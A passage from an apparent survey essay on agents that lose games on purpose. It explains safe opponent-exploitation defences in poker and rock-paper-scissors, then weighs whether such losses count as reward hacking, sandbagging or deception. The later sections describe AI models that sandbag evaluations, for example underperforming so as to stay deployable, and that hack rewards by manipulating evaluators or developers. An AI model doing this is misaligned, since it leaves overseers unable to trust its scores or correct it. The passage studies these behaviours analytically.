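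Deliberate underperformance would be hard to detect from results alone, because strange results also have innocent causes. Against six standard styles of Leduc Hold'em opponent, SAGE averaged 1.14 chips per game, while a simpler agent guided only by the equilibrium strategy averaged 0.95. Yet when the two played each other, SAGE won only 8% of the games and lost almost 3 chips per game. Someone who expected SAGE to win based on those averages might suspect that it had lost on purpose, but its method simply did badly against that opponent.

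A change in an opponent's apparent style is also weak evidence of deliberate deception. SAGE's estimates of several rivals shifted during a match. Strategist, for example, first looked aggressive and later like an equilibrium player, although the version tested chose its moves without a language model. An estimate can change because the opponent has changed or because more games have corrected an early misreading, and the estimate alone can't show which.

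## How a target can protect itself

In a two-player zero-sum game, opponents can't lure a target into a mistake if he sticks to an equilibrium strategy, but he gives up most of the profit he could make from weak players. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of a poker player who always folds. The best strategy against her is to raise every hand, whereas an equilibrium strategy would sometimes fold a bad one.

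A target can instead build a model of its opponent and best-respond to it, but this comes with no guarantee if the model is wrong (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*). The model can be wrong even without deception. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) finds that existing methods may never settle on an opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy doesn't change.

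### Taught, then exploited

Ganzfried and Sandholm describe an opponent who plays a certain way for several rounds to trick the target into exploiting that play, then exploits the target. They call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, a name that most likely comes from Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007).

Their own poker program, Deviation-Based Best Response, is open to this trick. It counts how often the opponent takes each action and blends the counts with N imaginary hands of equilibrium play:

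estimated frequency = (N × equilibrium frequency + times observed) / (N + hands observed)

Suppose an equilibrium player would raise half the time, and the program starts with N = 100 imaginary hands played that way. If the opponent then raises in 30 of 100 real hands, the program estimates that she raises 40% of the time. It then works out which hands she is probably raising with and plays a best response. It won more than an approximate equilibrium strategy did against several opponents, including programs from poker competitions. The imaginary hands stop it from overreacting to a few odd moves, but an opponent who keeps up a deception for long enough can still mislead it. After 300 raises in 1,000 hands, the estimate falls to 32%.

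Risking only past winnings does not necessarily protect a target. Suppose a target has won $50 in the first 50 rounds of a game whose value is zero, and decides to risk $1 per round for the next 50. Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that the opponent may have been playing an equilibrium strategy all along, in which case the $50 was luck. If the target now departs from equilibrium, his overall plan can lose money on average. They initially concluded that no player can exploit an opponent in this way and still guarantee the value of the game, but disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

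### Counting gifts instead of winnings

The solution is to count only what the opponent has given away by playing badly. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that an opponent's strategy is a gift if the target has at least one equilibrium strategy to which it isn't a best response. Against that equilibrium strategy, the opponent earns less than she could have, and in a zero-sum game the target gets the difference.

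Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, meaning mistakes by an opponent that profit a target who is playing safely. A target who plays each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays Rock. To exploit her, he has to play Paper more often, and he would then lose on average if she switched to Scissors.

Now add an invented fourth move, Thumb, which loses half a unit to each of the other three. The value of the game is still zero, but the equilibrium strategy earns half a unit whenever she plays Thumb. The target keeps a budget k, which starts at zero and changes after every round:

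kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(σₜ, aₜ) − v

Here σₜ is the mixed strategy he used in round t, aₜ is the move she made, u is his average payoff from that combination, and v is the value of the game. The rule, called Risk What You've Won in Expectation, has him choose in each round the strategy that does best against his opponent model, among those whose worst-case average payoff is no more than kₜ below v.

Suppose she plays Thumb once, so k is 1/2, and his model predicts that she will play Rock next. Always playing Paper could cost him a whole unit, which is more than he can risk. The best he can do within the budget is to play Paper with probability 3/4 and Rock with probability 1/4:

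| Her next move | His average payoff | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Paper | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Scissors | −1/2 | 0 |

If she plays Scissors, his budget drops to zero even if he drew Rock and won the round. The formula uses his average payoff, not the actual result, so luck can't add to the budget.

Adding up the formula over T rounds gives him an expected total of T × v plus whatever is left in the budget. The budget can't go below zero, because he never plays a strategy that could lose more than it contains. So he averages at least v per round, whatever she does and however well she knows his method.

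In poker, the target sees how his opponent played the cards she held, but not how she would have played others. In the version that Jeary and Turrini describe, he assumes that she would have played everything else as well as possible, which gives him the smallest budget consistent with what he saw.

The rule would stop the player in Kuhn's three-card game who builds a false image by bluffing too often. Her extra bluffs lose her nothing on average, so they don't count as gifts. The target's budget stays at zero and he keeps calling with the middle card a third of the time, which leaves her nothing to exploit. But the rule also keeps him from profiting when someone bluffs too much by mistake. A player gives him a gift only by doing something clearly worse, such as calling a bet with the lowest card.

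Ganzfried and Sandholm's other two algorithms use the budget in larger amounts. One, Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible, plays an equilibrium strategy until the budget can cover a full best response for one round. The other, Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation, saves the budget for a series of best responses at the end.

An earlier rule by McCracken and Bowling adds a small allowance to the budget in every round, whether or not the target has received a gift. The allowance might be β/t in round t, so its average shrinks towards zero. This lets the target try some exploitation even in rock-paper-scissors, but his guarantee holds only in an infinitely long match. With β = 1, the allowance adds up to about 7.5 units over 1,000 rounds, and a deceiver may be able to take that much without giving up anything first.

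### What the budget does to a hustler

A target can protect himself by limiting the stake so that his average loss to a strong player would be no more than he has already won. In the earlier two-game hustle, the hustler lost 1 unit by throwing game 1, and the target then let the stake rise from 1 unit to 10. A strong player who tried gained 0.6 on average per unit staked, so the hustler made an average of 5 units overall. If the target had limited the second stake to 1/0.6, or 5/3 units, she would have won back only 1 unit on average and broken even.

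Throwing more games doesn't help her. If she also throws the second game, he is 8/3 ahead and will accept a stake of up to 40/9. A game at that stake is worth 8/3 to her, so she breaks even again, because she can win back only the money she gave him.

She would do better to play honestly. Four times in five she wins game 1 and he stops. Otherwise she loses one unit and, on average, wins it back in game 2, so her expected total is 0.8 units. Game 1 accounts for 0.6 of that, which the target can avoid losing only by refusing to play it. The other 0.2 comes from game 2, because a target who risks his actual winnings also risks a unit that he won by luck. He can't correct this flaw with the gift formula, because in a pool hall he can't tell a thrown game from a lucky win.

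The limit reduces the target's average winnings from a weak player from 3.2 units, with a second stake of 10, to about 0.87, with a second stake of 5/3. He also needs to know the most that a strong player could win per unit. If he has no idea, he should assume that she never loses and stake no more than he has won.

### When nobody can solve the game exactly

Gift counting requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the solution back to the full game. The resulting strategy has small flaws that a perfect opponent could exploit.

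Jeary and Turrini replace v in the update formula with the worst-case payoff of the program's existing strategy. If that strategy could lose 0.05 units per hand, the program is now guaranteed to average no worse than −0.05 when it tries to exploit its opponent. Its budget now also grows whenever the opponent fails to exploit that strategy's flaws. A deceiver could deliberately ignore them for a while, but she can't end up with more than she would have made by exploiting them from the start.

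Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, use a similar standard, which they call adaptation safety. It requires only that adapting to the opponent not make a strategy more exploitable. They argue that the traditional guarantee is too strict, because a strategy for a large game is usually exploitable anyway.

### Restricted responses and a certificate

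A target can also hedge against his model being wrong by playing a restricted Nash response. To find it, he assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is best for her, then finds his equilibrium strategy for this modified game. If p is 0, the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

Intermediate values of p can reduce exploitability proportionally more than they reduce earnings. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that against one opponent who called too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 earned 46% of what a full best response would have earned and was only 6% as exploitable.

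Their method, called confidence-scheduled restricted responses, works as follows:

1. The agent sorts the opponent's actions into groups, such as "has a pair and is facing a raise", and counts how often she takes each action. When her cards are hidden, it spreads the count over the hands she might hold.
2. It compares these frequencies with those of an equilibrium player. It treats a difference as real only when a confidence interval lies entirely more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for repeated checking, and the chance of any false alarm against a fixed opponent is meant to be at most 5% per match.
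3. It builds a model from the smallest difference consistent with each interval and computes a restricted response.
4. Before playing that response, it searches the entire game for the strongest possible reply. The certificate is the amount per hand by which this reply would beat the value of the game. The agent plays the new strategy only if the certificate is within a preset budget.

The fourth step doesn't use the opponent model, so a deceiver can't increase the agent's worst-case loss by misleading it. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an older method that depends more on the model. It keeps a set of strategies that probably includes the opponent's real one, and is safe with high probability. A deceiver could defeat that kind of guarantee by switching to a strategy outside the set.

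Li and Huang tested their agent on Leduc Hold'em, a larger Leduc game with five ranks of card instead of three, and a small version of Liar's Dice. In the main Leduc comparison, it played 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. None of these opponents adapted or tried to deceive it. Gains are measured against equilibrium play, over the last fifth of the match:

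| Method | Average gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Largest possible loss per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified restricted responses | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Best response half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Equilibrium until test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not computed |
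| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

Li and Huang emphasise that their certified agent gained 6.2 times as much as the method that waits for proof of profit, but that method did very badly. Fixing p at 0.5 also did almost as well as adjusting it. The more important comparison is with the method that alternates between best response and equilibrium, which gained slightly more than the certified agent but could have lost 2.04 chips per hand to a good opponent, nearly 14 times the budget. The certified agent captured only about 18% of the profit available to a player who knew each opponent's strategy.

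In Liar's Dice, the certified agent gained 0.181 per hand, compared with 0.031 for the method that waits for proof. In the larger Leduc game, the gains were only 0.008 and 0.002.

Li and Huang also tried three opponents that changed their play. One computed a best response to every strategy the agent adopted, and another played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before starting to make mistakes. The third, "decoy-then-punish", behaved much like a hustler, playing badly until the agent tried to exploit it and then switching to a best response. In Leduc, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this third opponent, or about 7 chips over 800 hands. The same system without a budget lost 1.25 chips per hand, and as many as 3.24 in a single hand.

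Across the three games, Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands against these opponents and found none in which the expected loss exceeded the certificate by more than a small allowance for numerical error. They ran each opponent only five times per game, and the decoy followed a script instead of planning its bait to earn as much as possible. A cleverer deceiver might do better, but the guarantee still limits her to an average of 0.15 chips per hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands. That is more than she could take from a target who counts gifts, because she doesn't have to give this agent anything first.

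The certified agent is also slow to act. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when an equilibrium player would take it 10% of the time, the agent needs roughly 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but it gets only 40 to 155 observations per group in 800 hands of Leduc. In a separate test against 12 opponents with small, spread-out mistakes, it tried to exploit one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In the larger game, it earned nothing from three opponents whose blunders were worth about 1.3 chips per hand, because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely.

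This slowness means an opponent has to lose more to lure the target. In Liar's Dice, Li and Huang had to use a decoy with an especially large weakness, because the agent wouldn't have noticed a subtler one within 800 hands.

### Checking whether a strategy is fixed

A target could try to detect deception directly by testing whether the opponent's past moves fit a fixed strategy. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, combines two standard tests. A chi-squared test compares how often the player has made each move with how often the strategy would make it:

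χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose an opponent plays Rock 25 times, Paper 60 times and Scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If she were choosing at random with equal probability, χ² would exceed about 7.4 only 2.5% of the time. Here it is 33.5, so the target can reject the hypothesis that she is choosing this way.

The chi-squared test ignores the order of the moves. An opponent who cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors plays each a third of the time, yet a target who spots the pattern can win every round. Ganzfried therefore adds a runs test, which counts unbroken stretches of the same move. Twenty of each move in random order should produce about 41 runs. The cycle produces 60, more than five standard deviations above that.

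Ganzfried applied both tests to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. He rejected random play for 195 of them, 168 of whom failed only the runs test. He concludes that the other 305 were playing randomly, but 50 rounds are too few to rule out modest patterns.

One proposal is for the target to test whether its opponent is playing an equilibrium strategy before deciding whether to exploit it. The target plays an equilibrium strategy for a set number of rounds, then runs the test. If the opponent also seems to be playing an equilibrium strategy, the target keeps playing its own for the rest of the match. If not, the target builds a model of the opponent and responds to that.

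This keeps the target from taking pointless risks against strong opponents, but it doesn't stop a hustler, who wants to fail the test. Suppose she picks her moves at random for the first 100 rounds, with probabilities of 25% for Rock, 60% for Paper and 15% for Scissors. She breaks even on average, because the target is still playing each move equally often. A more general test for whether she is using some fixed strategy wouldn't catch her either, because she really is using one during those rounds.

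If her moves come out in exactly those proportions, the target's best response is Scissors. She switches to Rock and wins the next 13 rounds before Paper becomes the best response to his counts of her moves. He could lose fewer rounds by continuing to test whether her moves fit the earlier proportions. A player who really chose Rock 25% of the time would play it five times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts, so he could return to equilibrium play after five losses. She could respond by changing more gradually, winning less per round but going unnoticed for longer.

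### What each defence costs

The table compares these defences in two-player zero-sum games.

| Defence | What the target needs | Cost against honest weak opponents | What a deceiver can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | An exact equilibrium strategy | Most of the possible profit | Nothing |
| Counting gifts | An exact equilibrium strategy and the value of the game | No profit until they make a costly enough mistake | Win back what she gave away |
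| Certified restricted responses | A game small enough to search completely | Little or no profit for hundreds or thousands of hands | Take up to the budget in every hand |
| Testing before exploiting | An equilibrium strategy to compare with | Lost profit during the test rounds | Act weak during the test, then switch |
| Limiting the stake to past winnings | The strong player's largest possible edge, and the right to refuse a stake | Nearly three quarters of the profit in the pool example | Profit from honest losses, but not from thrown games |

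Some defences from earlier sections need less information. A no-regret learner doesn't have to solve the game, the ℵ-mechanism needs only types it can simulate, and rating floors need only past ratings.

When stakes rise, a gift budget kept in money protects the target better than a budget per hand. Half a unit earned in small games covers very little risk in a game ten times larger. But if an agent let its per-hand limit of 0.15 chips grow with the stakes, a tenfold increase would allow an opponent to take 1.5 chips per hand.

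When the opponent's skill is hidden, the target may not know the value of the game. Archibald's hustle-proof strategy addresses that problem, but it requires the target to know what kinds of players he might face.

### Outside two-player zero-sum games

Equilibrium play loses its guarantee when the players' interests aren't directly opposed. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends:

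| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Target swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Target goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and averages −0.1. But if the target plays this strategy against somebody who always goes straight, he averages −1.9. The target can guarantee himself at least −1 by always swerving.

In Chicken, a deceiver wants her opponent to play the safe strategy of always swerving. While he swerves 90% of the time, she averages −0.1 per round by always going straight. This is the same as her equilibrium average, so looking reckless doesn't lower her expected score. Once he learns to swerve every time, she gets 1 per round. If he plays the safe strategy from the beginning, she gets 1 per round from the start, without having to teach him to swerve.

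Counting gifts also fails when the game isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, whatever the deceiver gives up goes to the target, who can use it to cover later risks. But when two drivers crash and each loses 10, the deceiver's loss gives the target nothing to cover later risks with.

Ganzfried proposes a compromise called safe equilibrium. The target assumes that, with some probability ε, the other player will do her best to hurt him, and that she will otherwise act in her own interest. In Chicken, he can keep swerving 90% of the time if ε is below 10%, but should always swerve if ε is higher. The target has to choose ε himself. Ganzfried also proves that finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any fixed ε below 1, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

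In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini offer a method for two-player games that doesn't assume the worst about every opponent. The agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against a safety margin, which sets how much it is willing to lose if the prediction is wrong. An opponent that successfully misled the agent by losing early would raise that confidence, so the agent has to rely on the safety margin for protection.

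With three or more players, even a zero-sum game offers no such guarantee. One opponent's mistake may benefit another opponent instead of the target, and two opponents can work together, with one losing to the other on purpose. Jeary and Turrini note that researchers still disagree about the best strategy even in very small games of this kind. They suggest that a player could instead measure safety against the worst case of the strategy he already has. That would limit the extra harm from being misled, but the worst case may already be very bad, especially if his opponents cooperate against him.

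## Is it reward hacking, sandbagging or something else?

A target can protect itself without knowing why an agent loses on purpose, but the agent's designer needs to know why, because the fault might lie in the agent's reward, in the test that measures its ability, or in the target that believed it. There may also be no fault, if the agent is simply playing well. The closest existing labels are reward hacking, sandbagging, deception and multi-agent failure, and each would lead the designer to look for the fault in a different place.

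### Scoring well on the wrong thing

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

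Authors disagree about how "specification gaming" relates to "reward hacking". Dharna and colleagues treat the two as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit during training and "specification gaming" for what it does in deployment. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces them as synonyms but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. The rest of this section uses "reward hacking" for both.

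An agent rewarded for its total winnings over a match satisfies its specification when it deliberately loses a low-stakes game to win a high-stakes one. Whether it also achieves the intended outcome depends on whether its designer wanted money or a fair contest. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from an agent that flipped a block instead of stacking it to AlphaGo's Move 37, and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

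They also count the training environment as part of the specification. On this view, a designer who trains an agent only against gullible opponents has specified a task in which hustling works, even if the reward itself is correct.

### What fair dealing is worth

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical definition. They call the reward that the agent optimises the proxy, and the designer's real aim the true reward. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing moves, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

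J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

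In the two-game hustle against a trusting target, throwing game 1 earned 5.0 units and honest play earned 1.8. Suppose the agent's reward is its winnings, but its designer also values fair dealing and would give up D units to have a match without a thrown game. The hustle is then worth 5.0 − D to the designer, who prefers it to honest play only if D is below 5.0 − 1.8 = 3.2. At D = 2, the hustle is worth 3.0, so the designer still prefers it. At D = 4, it is worth only 1.0, so the designer prefers honest play even though the hustle earns the agent more reward.

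The agent makes the same moves whatever D is. The designer of a poker program may set D to zero, while a company whose agent bargains with its customers could set it far above 3.2. So we can't tell from the losing alone whether an agent is hacking its reward.

The figure of 3.2 holds only for a choice between these two policies. Suppose D is 2 and we add a careless hustler, who throws game 1 and then wins game 2 only 70% of the time instead of 80%. Her proxy reward of 3.0 is higher than that of honest play, but her value to the designer is only 1.0, which is lower. A similar pair of policies exists for any D above zero. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of policies is rich enough to allow small changes in any direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

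By that standard nearly every reward is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues concede their definition is arguably too strict. They add that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. At D = 2, for instance, training would push the careless hustler towards the full hustle, which the designer prefers to honest play.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that depends on a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when the agent follows the base policy, and the agent is hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy would. In a driving example, the proxy is average speed, the goal is a short commute, and the base is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, writes the condition in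 symbols equivalent to

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy).

If the base is honest play, which earns 1.8, the hustle is reward hacking when 5.0 − D < 1.8, so D must again exceed 3.2. If the base player is honest but careless and earns only 1.0, D must exceed 4.0.

The correlation requirement doesn't exclude hustling either. An honest player never throws a game, so the proxy and the true reward agree in all her matches. A designer who checked the proxy against records of honest play would find nothing wrong with it.

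The disagreement also depends on the opponent. Against the suspicious target, throwing and honest play were both worth 1.0 under the proxy. Because these values are equal, the two policies don't make the rewards hackable at any value of D.

Some researchers avoid relying on the designer's preferences by judging the act instead of the outcome. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a coding agent as hacking if it tampers with the tests for its code, even when its final answer is correct. Reading the tests doesn't count, because the rules given to the agent don't prohibit it. The officials who ejected the badminton pairs at the 2012 Olympics also judged what the players did. Under an act-based definition, whether throwing a game is a violation depends on whether the league bans it, not on what the loss earned.

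An instruction to win a match often leaves open whether the agent may lose part of it on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark of text games with a similar grey area. The games contain planted opportunities to cheat, such as solution files and the opponent's instructions, and the prompts tell agents to follow the rules of the game without specifying whether they may read other files. But an agent that loses early to mislead its opponent needs only legal moves, so it could play through that benchmark without touching any of the planted files.

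### Scoring badly on purpose

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. Summerfield and colleagues define it more broadly, as models strategically underrepresenting their abilities where this may be in their interests. An AI that loses early games of pool so that its opponent underestimates it fits the broad definition but not the narrow one, because the opponent isn't running an evaluation.

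Summerfield and colleagues discuss two experiments that show how broadly the word "sandbagging" is used. In one, the researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. In the other, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and read in its instructions that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The first model was following instructions, while the second behaved more like a hustler, since it accepted a lower score for the sake of what it could do later.

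Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts sandbagging, where a model does poorly on purpose, with over-optimisation of a reward, where it scores better than a well-aligned model would. A hustler does badly in game 1 and suspiciously well over the match, so someone might call her play sandbagging after looking only at game 1, or reward hacking after looking only at the match total.

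Evaluators can sometimes recognise sandbagging from the score alone. Clinicians who suspect a patient of faking a memory problem use multiple-choice questions. A patient who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, so one who scores well below that must know them and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small language models told to underperform developed a bias towards certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, a pattern this test isn't designed to detect. The test also wouldn't detect a careful hustler, who loses only as often as a weak player would.

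### When a lost game is a deception

Francis Rhys Ward and others have proposed a definition of deception that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply it to small games. One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
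3. The deceiver doesn't believe it.

In this sense, a target believes a proposition if he acts as though he had seen that it was true and would have acted differently had he seen that it was false. The deceiver intends her policy to bring about a decision if she would be willing to switch to another policy were that decision guaranteed to happen anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend or retreat. Its enemy sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 point for making the choice that suits its type, which for a weak army is to retreat. In equilibrium, even a weak army defends, which is the reverse of a hustle, where a strong player pretends to be weak. The weak army gives up 1 point to look strong and gains 2 because the enemy leaves it alone.

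The hustler passes the same test. The trusting target accepts game 2, as he would if he knew she was weak, but he would refuse if he knew she was strong. If he were certain to accept regardless of how game 1 went, she would earn 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 by playing honestly and only 5.0 by throwing game 1, so she throws it only to influence his decision.

The suspicious target also counts as deceived when he accepts game 2 from a strong player who threw game 1. He correctly estimates a 0.4 probability that she is strong, but he acts as he would if he knew she was weak. The definition therefore covers people who lose a reasonable gamble as well as people who are fooled.

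This definition doesn't include the reward or D, so a hustle can be deceptive even if the designer is pleased with it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which restates the definition, points out that any action can deceive, including a true statement or a strategic omission.

Some definitions of deception don't require intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, requires only that an AI system's signals lead someone to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the system. By that definition, an agent that learned the hustle by trial and error, with no model of its opponent's beliefs, would still be deceptive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the social game Among Us, similarly treats deception as an action that changes what other players believe and how they vote.

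These definitions cover a lot of ordinary play. An earlier survey, also called *AI Deception* (2023), includes bluffing by the poker program Pluribus and feints by AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. To distract its opponent, AlphaStar sent forces to places it wasn't going to attack.

### The fault in the target's model

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some circumstances harms its own results because of what other agents do, whether or not anyone intends it. By this definition, the agent that fails in the hustle is the target, because he accepted a game he should have refused.

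Manheim lists five ways this can happen:

- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Fishing fleets in separate regions can collapse a shared fish population even if no single fleet takes too much.
- **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, for example by spending money competing for resources that they could have shared.
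- **Adversarial optimisation:** an opponent finds situations where the victim's model works badly and steers towards them, as when a chess program chooses the openings its opponent plays worst.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence.
- **Goal co-option:** an opponent takes control of the system that the victim runs on, and can change its reward, data or output.

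Input spoofing is the closest match to the hustle. The victim builds a model from public data about the world and uses it to choose his actions. The opponent generates events that corrupt the model. Posting fake reviews on a rating site works this way, and so does deliberately losing a game of pool.

Hustling at pool seems closer to spoofing than to adversarial optimisation, though the match isn't perfect because the hustler's losses are real. Manheim distinguishes two ways for a trader to lure others into buying or selling. She can make real trades that move the price, which he classes as adversarial optimisation, or post orders and quickly cancel them, which he classes as spoofing. Like the first trader, a hustler spends real money on the deception. But the trader's victim misreads a real change in the market, whereas a thrown game doesn't change how good the hustler is at pool. It mainly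 affects the target's data about her.

Two variants of spoofing also fit cases from earlier sections. In active spoofing, the victim chooses which data to collect, and the opponent plants sources that look useful to the victim. A target who suggests a few low-stakes games to gauge a stranger's skill can fall for this. In filtering, the opponent only withholds evidence. Renault's informed player did this when she tossed a coin instead of acting on what she knew about the state.

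### Five agents

The table applies these definitions to five agents that lose on purpose. The last column lists who relies on a bad model in each case, as in Manheim's account.

| Agent | Reward hacking? | Evaluation sandbagging? | Deception? | Whose model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns the match total and hustles a rival | Only if D is above 3.2 | No | Yes | The rival's |
| Earns a separate reward for each game and throws games anyway | No | Only if a tester is meant to be misled | Only if it aims to change the rival's decision | The rival's, if he acts on the results |
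| Loses to meet weaker opponents and raise its win rate | Yes, if the designer wanted skill | Arguably | Yes, if people rely on the rating | The matchmaker's |
| Plays against its own evaluator | If the evaluator's verdict affects its reward | Yes | Yes | The evaluator's |
| Shapes its partner in self-play | Yes, if the designer wanted skill against outsiders | No | Depends on the method | The partner's |

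The agent with a separate reward for each game differs from the others. It loses 1.6 units of reward on average by throwing game 1, and nothing carries over to make up for it. This can't be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy. The agent may be exploring, or it may have learned the habit in earlier training that rewarded match totals. It could also be pursuing a goal that its reward doesn't describe. Its designer should find out which before changing the reward, because the reward already discourages the behaviour.

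Losing on purpose to meet weaker opponents doesn't raise an agent's overall win rate under a simple matchmaking system. Suppose the matchmaker always pairs an agent with an accurately rated opponent whose rating equals the agent's own, and each win or loss moves the agent's rating by 10 points. An honest agent wins half its games. If an agent with a true strength of 1800 throws 20 games, its rating falls to 1600, and it can then expect to win about 59 of the next 100 as its rating climbs back. That is just under half of all 120 games. The agent needs one win to regain the points from each loss, so its extra wins against weaker opponents at most offset the games it threw.

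The agent gains only if the designer leaves out the thrown games, for example by counting only the latest 100. Its win rate then rises from 50% to 59% with no gain in skill. This misleads a designer who uses win rate to measure skill, so it is one of the clearest examples of reward hacking in the table. The matchmaking rule is also part of the problem, since it belongs to the specification in Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy.

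It is harder to say whom this agent deceives. In the framework Sahbane and colleagues use, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A fixed rating formula never changes its policy, so it isn't an agent and can't hold beliefs or be deceived. Anyone deceived would have to be a person who reads the ratings, such as an organiser.

When the opponent is also the evaluator, several labels can apply at once. Suppose a tester plays a placement match against an agent, uses the result to set the difficulty of later tasks, and rewards the agent for each task it completes. An agent that deliberately loses the placement match is sandbagging the evaluation. It is also hacking the reward, because it completes more tasks without being any more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this "evaluator-level" hacking, in which the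 model comes to treat the evaluator as something it can manipulate. Krakovna and colleagues would connect this with reward tampering, since a task specification can exist partly in a person's head, where an agent in the real world may be able to change it. A model may also underperform to give its developers a false picture of it and so influence how they train it.

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or a partner that is also learning. If a single network plays both sides of a zero-sum game and its reward counts both, the gains and losses cancel, so it can't profit by misleading itself. But if the two players are separate learners, one could lose early games in a way that teaches the other a bad habit, then collect reward by exploiting it. If the designer wanted an agent that could beat outsiders, the training reward would then be a poor measure of success, because the agent may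 have learned only to beat a partner it taught to play badly. Manheim also warns that self-play can reinforce errors in a model by giving it incorrect feedback.

Dharna and colleagues' own classification shows how much depends on what the designers wanted. They list M-FOS, which learned to extort other learners in a repeated game, among examples of superhuman and optimal performance. They list a training method called PAIRED under reward hacking. In PAIRED, one agent designs tasks that are meant to be easy for a second agent and hard for a third, and its reward is the gap between their scores. In a robotics experiment, the designer agent seemed to learn to tell the other two apart and pushed much harder on the third, which widened the gap without producing useful tasks. Both systems influenced other learners to increase their reward, but the M-FOS researchers were looking for that and the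 PAIRED researchers wanted a fair test. (The PAIRED team never fully established how the designer agent told the others apart, and nobody in that story lost on purpose.)

### What to fix

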